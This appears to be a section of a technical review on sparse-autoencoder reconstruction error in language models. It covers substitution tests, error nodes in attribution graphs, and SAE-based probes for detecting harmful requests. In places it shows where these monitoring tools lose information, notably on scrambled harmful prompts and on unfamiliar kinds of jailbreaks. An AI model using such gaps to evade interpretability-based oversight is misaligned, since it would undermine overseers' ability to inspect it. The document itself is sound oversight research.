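Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, measured the consequences in Qwen3-8B with a BatchTopK SAE that uses 80 latents per token on average. They compared it with an SAE that uses cosine scoring, which multiplies the match in direction by $\|x\|^a$ instead of $\|x\|$ and lets training choose the exponent $a$. They divided tokens into quarters by activation length and calculated the share of variance explained in each. (A negative value means that always guessing the quarter's average activation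 would have been better.)

| Tokens, by activation length | Standard SAE | Cosine-scored SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Second quarter | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Third quarter | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Longest quarter | −183.5 | 0.33 |

The value of −183.5 is hard to reconcile with the overall result, since both SAEs explained 77% of the variance across all tokens. Naihin and Stambler note that each quarter's score is calculated by dividing the error by the variance within that quarter, which can be small. But they also report that the standard SAE's reconstructions in the longest quarter were 9.5 times as long as the activations. The error must then be at least 8.5 times as long as the activation, and its squared length at least 72 times as large. If that were typical of a quarter of all tokens, the overall score would be far below zero. They may have calculated the overall score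 differently or on different tokens. An independently trained SAE also failed on the longest quarter, with a score of −136, so the failure isn't specific to one training run. Its extent remains uncertain.

The learned exponent was about 0.26, so an activation 16 times as long as another gets scores only about twice as high. Cosine scoring left the overall error unchanged but produced a different dictionary. Most of the standard SAE's latents had no counterpart in the cosine-scored one, and 86% of the activity of these latents fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest activations. In a variant where each latent has its own exponent, the best single latent identified a labelled concept with 81% accuracy on average, compared with 67% for the standard SAE. The advantage disappeared in the deep layers of some older models that normalize their activations differently.

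Delisle and Tan's results show more directly how an activation's length can cause error. On the few tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents helped to rebuild the dominant direction, which left almost none for the rest of the activation. When Delisle and Tan removed that direction before encoding and added it back to the reconstruction afterward, the squared error outside it on these tokens fell from about 21,000 to 2,500 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Most of that error evidently arose because too few latents were left, and had little to do with how much information the tokens carried.

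Their figures also make it possible to calculate how much of the error outside the dominant direction falls on the long tokens:

| Model | Long tokens, share of all tokens | Share of error, standard SAE | Share of error, dominant direction removed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.9% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.9% | 26% | 4.6% |

In Qwen, 2% of the tokens account for about a quarter of this error. In GPT-2 and Pythia, long tokens account for less than their proportional share, so length doesn't have the same effect in every model.

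Long activations are not generally information-rich either. In Delisle and Tan's regressions on eight models, length explained at most 1.3% of the variance in token frequency and 5.5% in entropy. It explained 2% to 6% of the variance in next-token loss in five models, but 15% to 32% in Llama-3.1-8B and the two Gemma models. These are linear fits, so a few extreme tokens can dominate them. In Pythia-1.4B, a rank correlation, which limits the influence of extremes, showed a moderate link (0.54) between a token's frequency and how far its activation lies from the average along the dominant direction.

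Activation length probably doesn't explain why the tokens that Engels and colleagues found are hard to reconstruct. It was one of the predictors that did much worse than the probe, and they also left out the start of every passage, where many massive activations occur. Delisle and Tan found that leaving out only the first token in Llama-3.1-8B cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%, so the same precaution would not be enough for that model.

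Absolute error, which Engels and colleagues used, may also be the wrong measure. Many recent models divide an activation by its length before each layer uses it, so relative error probably better reflects the effect on the model's output. Naihin and Stambler swapped either the directions or the lengths of activations between random pairs of tokens in Qwen3-8B. Swapping directions changed the output 219 times as much as swapping lengths, measured by KL divergence. The results on predictability don't identify the tokens with the largest relative error, which may differ from those with the largest absolute error.

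### Forks in reasoning

None of this establishes whether the error is large where a model makes a decision. Models that reason in writing are a natural place to look. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that such models generate most tokens with near certainty, but at a minority of points they spread their probability over several continuations. It calls the tokens at these points "forking tokens" because the choice often changes the direction of the reasoning. On competition mathematics problems, the paper varied randomness separately at forking tokens and at other tokens, and concluded that forking tokens benefit from more randomness than the others.

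A token can have high entropy without affecting the model's decision. For example, a model might be undecided between "so" and "therefore" when either leads to the same answer. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews this research and finds no agreement on whether high-entropy tokens mark points where the reasoning could branch or just uncertainty. One study it cites improved accuracy by discarding high-entropy tokens. To identify the decisive tokens, an experimenter would have to change each one and check whether the answer changes.

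There is a theoretical reason to expect high reconstruction error at these points. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) models the activation on a piece of reasoning as a sum of two components. One is a fixed cue that recurs in many pieces of reasoning, such as the direction for the word "wait". The other is the varied content of the reasoning, which is spread over many directions. A penalty on latent values favors the cue, because a single latent can represent it, while the content requires many latents with small values. The latents may then show that the model is reconsidering something, while much of what it is reconsidering ends up in the error. This argument assumes an idealized SAE whose dictionary already contains the right directions, and it does not rest on measurements of error on real text.

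The main gap is that none of the work described here reports SAE error at forks in reasoning or breaks it down by part of speech, so it isn't known whether verbs, names or negations such as "not" have unusually large errors. The only direct evidence about surprise is the comparison with the model's loss, which has the problems described above. A test at forks would have to measure the error on the activation from which the model predicts its next token. If the next token could be either "wait" or "so", that activation is at the preceding token, and the error on "wait" itself would come one position too late.

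## Does the missing part change the output more than its size suggests?

On average, the missing part changes the output little more than its size suggests. Replacing GPT-2's activations with their reconstructions changes the model's predictions two to four and a half times as much as adding random noise of the same size, but random noise has an unusually small effect for its size. Most of the excess disappears in a comparison with more realistic changes. The effect varies widely between tokens, and nobody has shown that it is largest on the tokens that decide an answer.

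### The substitution test and its flattering score

Researchers measure the effect of the missing part by substituting reconstructions for the activations at one layer, and many papers turn the result into a score called loss recovered. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, defines it from three values of the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

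Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with the reconstructions replacing the activations, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with the activations set to zero, which erases everything the model has computed up to that layer.

Suppose the loss is 2 for the original model, 3 with the SAE's reconstruction and 13 with the layer destroyed. The score is (13 − 3) / (13 − 2) = 91%, even though the model has lost nearly two thirds of the probability it gave to the right token. That probability is typically 13.5% at a loss of 2 and 5% at a loss of 3. The score is high only because destroying the layer raises the loss so much that almost any other increase looks small by comparison.

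Real scores have the same problem. Delisle and Tan's SAEs raised GPT-2's loss from 3.96 to 4.04. If zeroing the layer left GPT-2 assigning equal probability to each of its roughly 50,000 tokens, its loss would be 10.8 and these SAEs would score 98.8%. Anders and Bloom (2024) write in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* that good SAEs generally score between 80% and 99%, and that at 80% the model performs like a much smaller one.

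The score also depends on how the experimenter destroys the layer. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that setting activations to zero puts a network into states it never reaches in normal use, which inflates $L_{\text{zero}}$, so it substitutes the batch's average activation instead. If that gave a loss of 8 instead of 13 in the example, the same SAE would score 83%. The increase in loss from using the SAE would still be 1 nat, because it doesn't depend on how the layer is destroyed.

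Like an average FVU, neither number shows which tokens the reconstruction harms most. If the loss rises by 0.1 nats on each of nine tokens and by 9.1 nats on a tenth, the average increase is also 1 nat, but the probability of the correct tenth token falls by a factor of about 9,000. A reconstruction also sometimes makes the true next token more likely, which can offset increases in loss on other tokens.

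A good score on the substitution test isn't evidence that the latents are meaningful, either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with some weights frozen at random values during training did only modestly worse on cross-entropy and KL divergence than fully trained ones. The test measures how much useful information gets through the dictionary, but an overseer also has to be able to understand that information.

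### Comparing the error with random noise

An increase in loss is hard to judge without knowing how much other errors of the same size would increase it. Wes Gurnee made this comparison in 2024, and Lee and Heimersheim later repeated his experiment in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024). Gurnee used GPT-2 small and public SAEs for its residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. He ran the experiment on 2 million tokens, in 16,000 passages of 128 tokens.

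For each activation $x$, Gurnee picked a random point at the same distance from $x$ as its reconstruction, so the two errors differed only in direction. Gurnee then substituted the reconstruction and the random point for $x$ in turn, one layer at a time, and measured the KL divergence from the model's original predictions.

The reconstructions changed the predictions more than the random points did at every layer, with an average KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high. They also increased cross-entropy loss two to four times as much. The whole distribution of KL values was higher, so a few extreme tokens didn't cause the difference. Reconstructions tend to have smaller norms than the original activations, but Gurnee found that this didn't explain the result.

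Small errors on many tokens might add up if they point in similar directions, while random errors would tend to cancel. To test this, Gurnee substituted the reconstruction at only the 32nd token of each passage and measured the change in predictions there and over the next 16 tokens. All the effects were smaller, but the reconstruction still changed the prediction at the 32nd token more than twice as much as noise did.

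The gap was much smaller for SAEs trained on the output of GPT-2's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Their KL divergence was 0.9 to 1.7 times that of random changes. Gurnee had expected a smaller gap, because a residual stream SAE replaces the combined output of all earlier layers, while an attention SAE affects the output of only one.

Individual tokens vary widely around the averages. For several tokens at layer 6, Gurnee drew 500 random points each and compared their effects with that of the reconstruction. Many reconstructions were about as harmful as typical noise, and many others were far worse. The gap tended to be larger when the error was larger, and it correlated weakly with the number of active latents. The best predictor of a token's gap was its gap at other layers. Some tokens therefore seem to be consistently hard to represent, although this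 is partly to be expected, since neighboring layers of the residual stream share much of their content.

Gurnee couldn't find what these tokens have in common. The 20 with the largest average gaps looked rare, but the correlation between frequency and gap was about zero. A rare token's average comes from only a few examples, so rare tokens will be overrepresented at both ends of any such list. The lack of correlation is a little surprising, because rare tokens had larger errors when Dooms and Wilhelm gave them to GPT-2 without other text. Either rarity matters less in ordinary passages, or the larger errors on rare tokens aren't especially harmful for their size.

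### Why random directions are too gentle

Gurnee's random points were equally likely to lie in any direction from the activation, but activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, so a random change has on average 1/768 of its squared length in each. If the later layers responded mainly to 50 of these directions, only 6.5% of a random change's squared length would fall in them. An error made of missing concepts might have half of its squared length there, nearly eight times as much.

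Small disturbances may also have little effect on a network's output. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, pushed GPT-2's activations in random directions and found that the output barely changed at first. In one set of trials, it stayed nearly constant until the activation had turned by about 40 degrees. When they started from artificial activations instead of real ones, the output began to change immediately. *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge* (2025) describes a similar effect, where the output can stay nearly the same for most of the path from one input to another and then change suddenly.

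Heimersheim and Mendel suggest that the network suppresses small amounts of noise in each concept. If it ignored any change below 0.3 in a concept's strength, a disturbance that changed 100 concepts by 0.1 each would have no effect, while one that changed a single concept by 1 would have its full effect. Both disturbances have the same squared length, 1, if the concepts' directions are at right angles. Random noise resembles the first disturbance, and the error from an SAE that misses a concept resembles the second. Heimersheim and Mendel caution that the plateaus may have simpler explanations.

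A fairer comparison needs changes that resemble the differences between real activations. An obvious choice is a step from the current activation $x$ toward the activation $x_1$ of some other token, which Heimersheim and Mendel used (though they didn't test SAE errors). Lee and Heimersheim point out that such a step also removes part of the original. Going a fraction $t$ of the way gives

$$x + t\,(x_1 - x) = (1 - t)\,x + t\,x_1$$

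so every concept in $x$ becomes weaker while the new ones come in. Steps of this kind changed the output more than comparable steps that left the original activation alone, which would make SAE errors look too harmless. They therefore used the difference between two unrelated activations, $x_1 - x_2$, as the direction of the change, and scaled it to the length of the SAE's error.

| Direction of the change | Weakness as a comparison |
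|---|---|
| Uniformly random | Falls mostly where activations hardly vary |
| From $x$ toward another activation | Also weakens everything in $x$ |
| Difference between two other activations | Subtracts concepts that may not be present in $x$ |

Most of the excess disappeared in this last comparison. At layer 6, reconstructions from SAEs with various numbers of active latents produced nearly the same average KL divergence as artificial activation differences that matched the variation of real ones. Lee's longer write-up of the experiments (2024) reports that the reconstructions had a larger effect than these differences at some layers and a smaller one at others. The results also made Heimersheim less confident in the earlier finding that steps toward real activations have an unusually large effect, since removing the original activation may explain much of it.

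Another experiment on GPT-2 supports this reply. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) moved an activation gradually toward a second real activation, and in another run toward the SAE's reconstruction of that second activation. The output changed suddenly in both runs, only slightly later in the one toward the reconstruction. They conclude that reconstructions mostly behave like real activations but have lost some information.

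The reply resolves the puzzle by showing that SAE errors are about as harmful as realistic changes of the same size, but the damage is no smaller than before. A realistic change can alter what an activation means, so for an overseer these errors are worse than noise that barely affects the model's output.

### Putting parts of the error back

If damage generally scales with the size of the missing part, restoring half of that part should undo about half of the damage. Engels and colleagues tested this by splitting the error into a linear part, which a fixed matrix can predict from the activation, and a nonlinear remainder. Using SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they replaced each activation with the reconstruction alone, the reconstruction plus the linear part, or the reconstruction plus the nonlinear part. Adding both parts would restore the original activation exactly.

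They then added each part to the reconstruction and calculated what share of the SAE's increase in loss it removed. For example, if the reconstruction alone raises the loss by 0.2 nats and adding the linear part cuts the increase to 0.1, that part recovers 50%. This version of loss recovered doesn't use a destroyed layer, so it avoids the inflation described above. They used each part's average length and the share of the variance it restored to estimate how much it should recover.

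Both estimates were reasonably accurate for both parts, though the linear part may have recovered slightly more than its size predicted. But the test compares two large portions of the error, averaged over many tokens. The average effect could follow size closely even if errors of the same size had ten times as much effect on some tokens as on others.

Other results also suggest that larger errors do more harm. Anders and Bloom tested SAEs trained on passages of 128 tokens. Beyond that length, both the reconstruction error and the model's loss after substitution rose sharply. Delisle and Tan reduced the error by handling the dominant direction separately. At the same number of active latents, the error outside that direction fell by up to 34% and the damage from substitution by up to 44%.

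### Equal errors with unequal effects

A simple approximation shows why two errors of the same size can do different amounts of harm. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, use it to measure how much a prediction depends on each layer. Let $g$ be the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activation would raise the log-probability of the next token fastest. Its length is the rate of that increase. Replacing $x$ with $x - e$ then changes the log-probability by about

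$$\Delta \log p \approx -\,g \cdot e = -\,\|g\|\,\|e\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the error. The effect depends on the size of the error, on how sensitive the prediction is at that token, and on whether the error points in a direction that matters. With an error of length 10 and a cosine of 0.2, a gradient of length 0.05 gives a loss increase of 0.1 nats, and a gradient of length 0.5 gives an increase of 1 nat.

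So the harm could concentrate on sensitive tokens even if the error were the same size everywhere, and measuring only error size would not reveal this. But the approximation holds only for small changes. It can fail badly when the activation is on a plateau, where the gradient stays close to zero until the output suddenly changes.

Comparisons between dictionaries also show that the direction of the error matters. When Lee and Heimersheim scaled errors to equal lengths, those from ordinary SAEs changed the output more if the SAE had fewer active latents. This may be because an SAE with few active latents has to leave out important content, while one with more leaves out mostly minor details. SAEs trained on the model's predictions, instead of on squared error alone, had large errors that changed the output little. *ReSAE* (2026) describes SAEs for Pythia-1.4B that train only on what remains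 of each activation after subtracting a linear prediction. They explained less variance than ordinary SAEs but preserved the model's predictions better when several layers were replaced at once.

Zeng and colleagues report an extreme case, in which reconstructions improved the model's predictions. Their SAE covers nine layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each token, it reconstructs the activation only at the layer that the prediction depends on most. With 64 active latents, its reconstructions lowered the average loss by 0.20 nats, while those of an ordinary TopK SAE raised it by 0.10. They argue that their SAE removes parts of the activation that don't contribute to the prediction.

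However, the method uses the true next token to choose the layer, both in training and in the test, so the choice can convey information about the answer even though the reconstruction itself doesn't contain it. A choice among nine layers can convey up to 2.2 nats, far more than the 0.20 nats gained, so some of the improvement may come from this choice. The result is therefore weak evidence that ordinary reconstruction errors can be beneficial.

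### Reconstruction quality and the effects of latents

Overseers also use dictionaries to predict what will happen if they remove or strengthen particular latents. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, found almost no relationship between how good the reconstruction is and how reliable these predictions are.

They took the most active latents on a prompt, usually 16, and removed many different subsets of them. After each removal they measured one behavior, such as how strongly the model preferred the correct form of a verb. They then fitted a model that adds up a fixed effect for each latent. This model fails when latents interact. For example, if either of two latents is enough to produce the plural verb, removing one does nothing but removing both changes the answer, so no sum of separate effects can fit.

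Ma and colleagues tested the predictions on subsets that they hadn't used for fitting. Sign error is the share of subsets for which the predicted change had the wrong direction. Selection regret is how far the subset with the best predicted score fell short of the subset that was really best. They compared both with the FVU on each prompt, and also with the additivity residual, which is the share of the variation in behavior that the simple model left unexplained. The comparison covered six SAEs at layer 17 of Gemma-3 1B, with 1,800 measurements for each behavior. These are the rank correlations:

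| Behavior | FVU and sign error | FVU and regret | Additivity residual and sign error | Additivity residual and regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated name | −0.08 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Matching a verb to its subject | −0.11 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Choosing which of two people receives something | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The values in the FVU columns are close to zero or slightly negative, but they would be clearly positive if larger reconstruction errors made the effects of latents harder to predict. The additivity residual does better, but it has an advantage because it measures how badly the same simple model fits. The correlations also pool six SAEs, so differences between the SAEs could partly hide a relationship within each one.

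The experiment behind this finding never removes the reconstruction error, so the finding is not evidence that the error is harmless. Ma and colleagues subtract latents from the original activation and leave everything else in place, including the part the dictionary missed. With no latents removed, the model computes with its original activation, however bad the reconstruction is. They chose this design because the missing part can affect behavior and would otherwise confound the comparison between SAEs.

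FVU is therefore a poor guide to the risk that an overseer mispredicts the effect of combining several latents. The experiment does not measure the harm from leaving the error out, but the substitution tests suggest that this harm does grow with the error's size on average.

### Whether the damage falls on decisive tokens

The evidence so far links large effects to large errors, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained and doesn't establish a link to decisive tokens. In the closest thing to a direct test, Anders and Bloom gave GPT-2 small 1,000 passages from Lambada, a benchmark in which the model must supply a missing word. The intact model got 26.6% of them right. Substituting reconstructions barely changed accuracy at early layers but lowered it appreciably at late layers.

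They sorted the passages into four groups, according to whether the intact model and the model with reconstructions each gave the right answer. All four groups had roughly the same distributions of squared error and of changes in cross-entropy loss. If large errors had caused the changes in the answers, the passages whose answer changed should have had larger errors than the rest.

The test could not settle the question because Anders and Bloom averaged both quantities over the whole passage, which could have hidden a much larger error on the decisive tokens. The model predicts the answer from the last token, but in an 80-token passage with equal errors, doubling the error on that token would raise the average by only about 1%.

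Anders and Bloom also found that a passage harmed by the substitution at one layer might be helped at another. This finding and Gurnee's, that the same tokens cause trouble across layers, can both hold because they rest on different measurements. KL divergence is large whenever the predictions change a lot, in either direction, while Anders and Bloom tracked whether the correct answer became more or less likely. The predictions for a token could therefore change a lot at every layer, even if the correct answer became more likely at some layers and less likely at others. In some passages, the correct answer lost probability but still became the model's top choice because its competitors lost more, so a change in loss doesn't reliably show even whether the model's answer changes.

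Gurnee's results have a different limitation, because an error at one token can affect the model's prediction at a later one. In "The keys to the RED cabinet in Szombathely", the model chooses between "is" and "are" after reading the town's name. If the dictionary lost the plural on "keys", the verb prediction would get worse at the end of "Szombathely". Gurnee's main experiment replaced the activations of all tokens at once, so the error would seem to come from the town's name. The single-token version avoids this confusion, but it always replaced the 32nd token, whether or not anything depended on it.

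## Does the error term hold what an overseer is looking for?

The error term sometimes holds what an overseer is looking for. When researchers trace how a language model arrived at an output, more than a third of the influence on that output can come from the reconstruction error, even with dictionaries from late 2026. For one disguised request for malware, the trace contained so much error that nobody could connect the model's refusal to the request. A dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, however, kept nearly all the information needed to detect familiar kinds of harmful requests, though it spread that information over several latents. On unfamiliar kinds, a detector that used the reconstruction did noticeably worse than one that used the full activation.

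### The error as part of a circuit

To explain an answer, researchers can draw the model's computation as a graph, with its parts as nodes and their effects on one another as edges. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) built such graphs for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The SAEs were trained on each layer's residual stream and on the outputs of its attention heads and its MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Each activation is exactly the sum of its reconstruction and the error, so the graph can include every active latent and every error at every token as nodes without changing the model's computation. Each error vector is a single node, however many missing concepts it contains. In these SAEs the errors held 1% to 15% of the variance.

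To find the nodes that matter, Marks and colleagues used pairs of prompts that call for different answers, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let $m$ be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's indirect effect is the change in $m$ when the experimenter runs the first prompt but gives the node the value $a'$ that it has on the second:

$$\text{IE} = m(\text{first prompt},\ a \leftarrow a') - m(\text{first prompt})$$

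An error node that contained the plural would have a large indirect effect.

Measuring this directly takes a separate run of the model for every node, so researchers estimate it. The simplest estimate multiplies the change in the node's value by the gradient of $m$. Marks and colleagues found this accurate for most nodes in Pythia-70M but too low in the earliest layers, so they averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values. The simple estimate can fail badly in larger models. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) found that its correlation with direct measurements for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large was 0.006, against 0.956 for the paper's own method. An error node's apparent importance therefore depends partly on how the researcher estimated it.

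Marks and colleagues tested their graphs on sentences in which the verb has to agree with its subject. They kept some nodes, fixed the others at their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. Fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of it, while a circuit made of individual neurons needed about 1,500 to preserve half. The comparison slightly favors their graphs because an error node is a whole vector and a neuron is a single number, so they repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could perform. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did less damage.

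But the errors alone were not enough for the model to choose the verb. When Marks and colleagues kept every error and removed only a few nodes from the circuit, the model could no longer pick the right form. So the model needed the errors to perform well, but an overseer looking for the plural would have found it mostly among the latents. Verb agreement is an easy case, though, because almost every English sentence contains an example the dictionary can be trained on.

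### Tracing a single prompt

The larger tracing studies use transcoders instead of SAEs. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP and reconstructs its output, so it can replace the MLP. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer version, in which a latent at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

They first replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, which had ten million latents and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts, evidently because small errors at each layer add up. They had chosen prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, which excluded the easiest cases.

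Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the errors back. For each layer and token, they subtract the reconstructed MLP output from the true one and include the difference as an error node. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between tokens, at their values on the given prompt. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that this match holds only for that prompt, because the errors are specific to it.

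An exact match is little evidence of the dictionary's quality, since even a useless dictionary would produce one if the error nodes supplied everything. It also doesn't guarantee that the corrected model responds to changes as the original does. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later were similar in direction (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

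Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. The graph can show that an error at the word "password" activated a latent for refusal, but not what produced the error. Tracing the graph backward from the output therefore ends either at the words of the prompt or at an unexplained error.

### How a graph assigns influence

The weight of an edge is the value of the source node multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. To turn these weights into influence, researchers drop the minus signs and scale each node's inputs to add up to one. The influence of a path is the product of the scaled weights along it. If $A$ is the matrix of scaled weights, adding up paths of every length gives

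$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

For example, suppose an output receives +6 from latent P, −2 from latent Q and +2 from an error node. Their shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. P gets 75% of its input from the words of the prompt and 25% from another error node, and Q gets all of its input from the words. The words then have 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.2 = 65% of the influence on the output, and error nodes have the other 35%.

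The 65% is the replacement score, the share of influence that reaches the output from the prompt without passing through an error node. The completeness score is higher, about 81% in the example. It is the average share of each node's direct input that does not come from errors, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. The gap between the two scores grows as paths get longer. In a chain of five steps where errors supply 10% of the input at every step, completeness is 0.90 but replacement is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

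A node's influence also differs from the effect of removing it. Two error nodes that contribute +5 and −5 cancel out, so removing both would change nothing, but they count as 10 units of influence. The replacement score measures how much of the explanation an overseer can follow, and it can understate or overstate how much the answer depends on the error nodes.

### Short, long and unusual prompts

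On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for their cross-layer transcoder. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was 0.78 but the replacement score was only 0.37, so error nodes had 63% of the influence.

Path length probably explains most of that difference. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer one. If every step loses the same share to error, replacement scores should be about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the reported values. But shorter paths may omit steps that the model takes. Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt on which the per-layer graph contains latents for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforce one another over several layers. The cross-layer graph omits this reinforcement, so if the model really works that way,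 the cross-layer graph is less faithful even though it has less error.

More recent figures are similar. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base and averaged the scores over 100 prompts. It kept only prompts on which the model correctly predicted a fairly rare next token without giving it a probability near 1. Its method allows each token 360 active latents in total, chosen across all 36 layers, while the per-layer version allows ten in each layer.

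| Sparsity rule | Active latents per token | FVU | Completeness | Influence from error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.902 | 38% |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.897 | 41% |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.889 | 42% |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.894 | 42% |

JumpReLU had the largest error but the second-highest replacement score, which measures the share of influence that flows outside the error. It scored slightly better than Per-Layer TopK. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to JumpReLU's extra latents, which give influence more paths that avoid the error.

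In a 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues further trained a GPT-2 transcoder so that its reconstructions would preserve the model's predictions. The KL divergence after substitution fell from 0.33 to 0.20 and the FVU barely changed, but the replacement score dropped from 0.723 to 0.705. A dictionary can thus distort the model's output less while leaving slightly more of the computation unexplained.

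The error also varies by layer. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer ten latents, FVU was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers, above 40% in layers 15 to 19, and below 4% in the last. Letting the layers compete for latents lowered FVU by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points in the layers where it was highest. Ameisen and colleagues found that latents in the middle layers tend to represent more abstract concepts than those near the input or output. If the same holds for Qwen, the dictionary is least accurate where an overseer might look for a plan or a judgment about a request.

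None of these scores apply to very long prompts. Lindsey and colleagues list as an open question whether attribution graphs can handle thousands or hundreds of thousands of tokens, the length of many AI agents' working records. With one error node per token in each of its 36 layers, Qwen3-8B would have 360,000 error nodes on a 10,000-token prompt. The review also reports that even in ordinary use, there are often too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

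The clearest failure, described by Ameisen and colleagues, involves a request for an office macro to steal passwords, with the letters scrambled and some capitalized at random. The model refused. The graph contained latents related to refusal just before the model's answer, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

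The scrambled words presumably mattered to the decision, because without a harmful request the model would have had nothing to refuse. But this is a single prompt, and the large error may have come from the spelling alone. Ameisen and colleagues say it isn't surprising that a dictionary does badly on text so unlike its training data. Scrambling a harmless request in the same way would help separate the two explanations. If that produced just as many error nodes, the error would be a sign of strange text, whether or not anything important depended on that text.

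### Gaps without an error node

A graph in which error nodes play little part can also leave out the decisive step. Ameisen and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph for its answer, "B", led back to a latent that responds to text following the letter B. It didn't show how the model had recognized 1945 as the right year, because that happened through attention, and the graph takes attention patterns as given.

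Inactive latents cause a similar problem. In the same model, latents for "can't answer" are active unless latents for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer about an unfamiliar person, an overseer would need to know why the "can't answer" latents were off, but by default the graph includes only active latents. A high replacement score therefore doesn't guarantee that the graph explains the decision.

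### Detecting harmful requests

An overseer may only want to know whether a request is harmful, without tracing how the model responds to it. The standard tool is a linear probe trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an SAE could do better. They expected probes built from a few meaningful latents to depend less on accidental patterns in the training examples and so work better on new kinds of prompts.

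The experiment used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, two public collections. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are texts meant to make a model ignore its safety training. Some innocent prompts contained harmful-looking text but asked only for a harmless task, such as counting its words. There were 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 prompts from other collections tested whether the probes worked under new conditions, with different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, such as putting the text in capitals.

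The linear probe on the full activation had an AUC of 1.0 on training and validation prompts and above 0.999 on the new kinds of prompts. AUC here is the probability that the probe scores a harmful prompt above a harmless one. A probe using the best single latent did much worse and could not fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 latents fit the training data and handled similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new kinds.

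Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and gave basic research on them lower priority. But SAEs did help them find a flaw in an early version of their data, which had questions only among the harmless prompts. They noticed it because one of the latents that best separated the two groups of prompts responded to question marks. Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for this kind of unplanned discovery. Correcting the data also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to treat question marks as a sign of safety.

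### Lost or spread out

A probe on a few latents can fail because the information is in the reconstruction error, or because the latents contain it in a form that no small group captures. Smith and colleagues also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction, which helps distinguish these explanations.

Suppose a linear probe has weights $w$. Its score on the reconstruction is

$$w \cdot \hat{x} = w \cdot b + \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

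Here $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$, $d_i$ is its dictionary direction and $b$ is the decoder's offset. The score is a weighted sum of latent values plus a constant, so a linear probe on all the latents can match any linear probe on the reconstruction. If the reconstruction probe succeeds and a probe on one latent fails, the reconstruction contains the information, but it is spread across several latents. If the activation probe succeeds but the reconstruction probe fails, the error probably contained useful information.

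On prompts similar to the training data, the reconstruction probe's AUC was only 0.0018 below the activation probe's. The reconstruction was missing almost nothing relevant, so single latents did poorly because the information was spread across many of them. On the new kinds of prompts, the gap was 0.048. If the activation probe's AUC was about 0.999, the reconstruction probe's was about 0.95, so it ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one about 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the activation probe.

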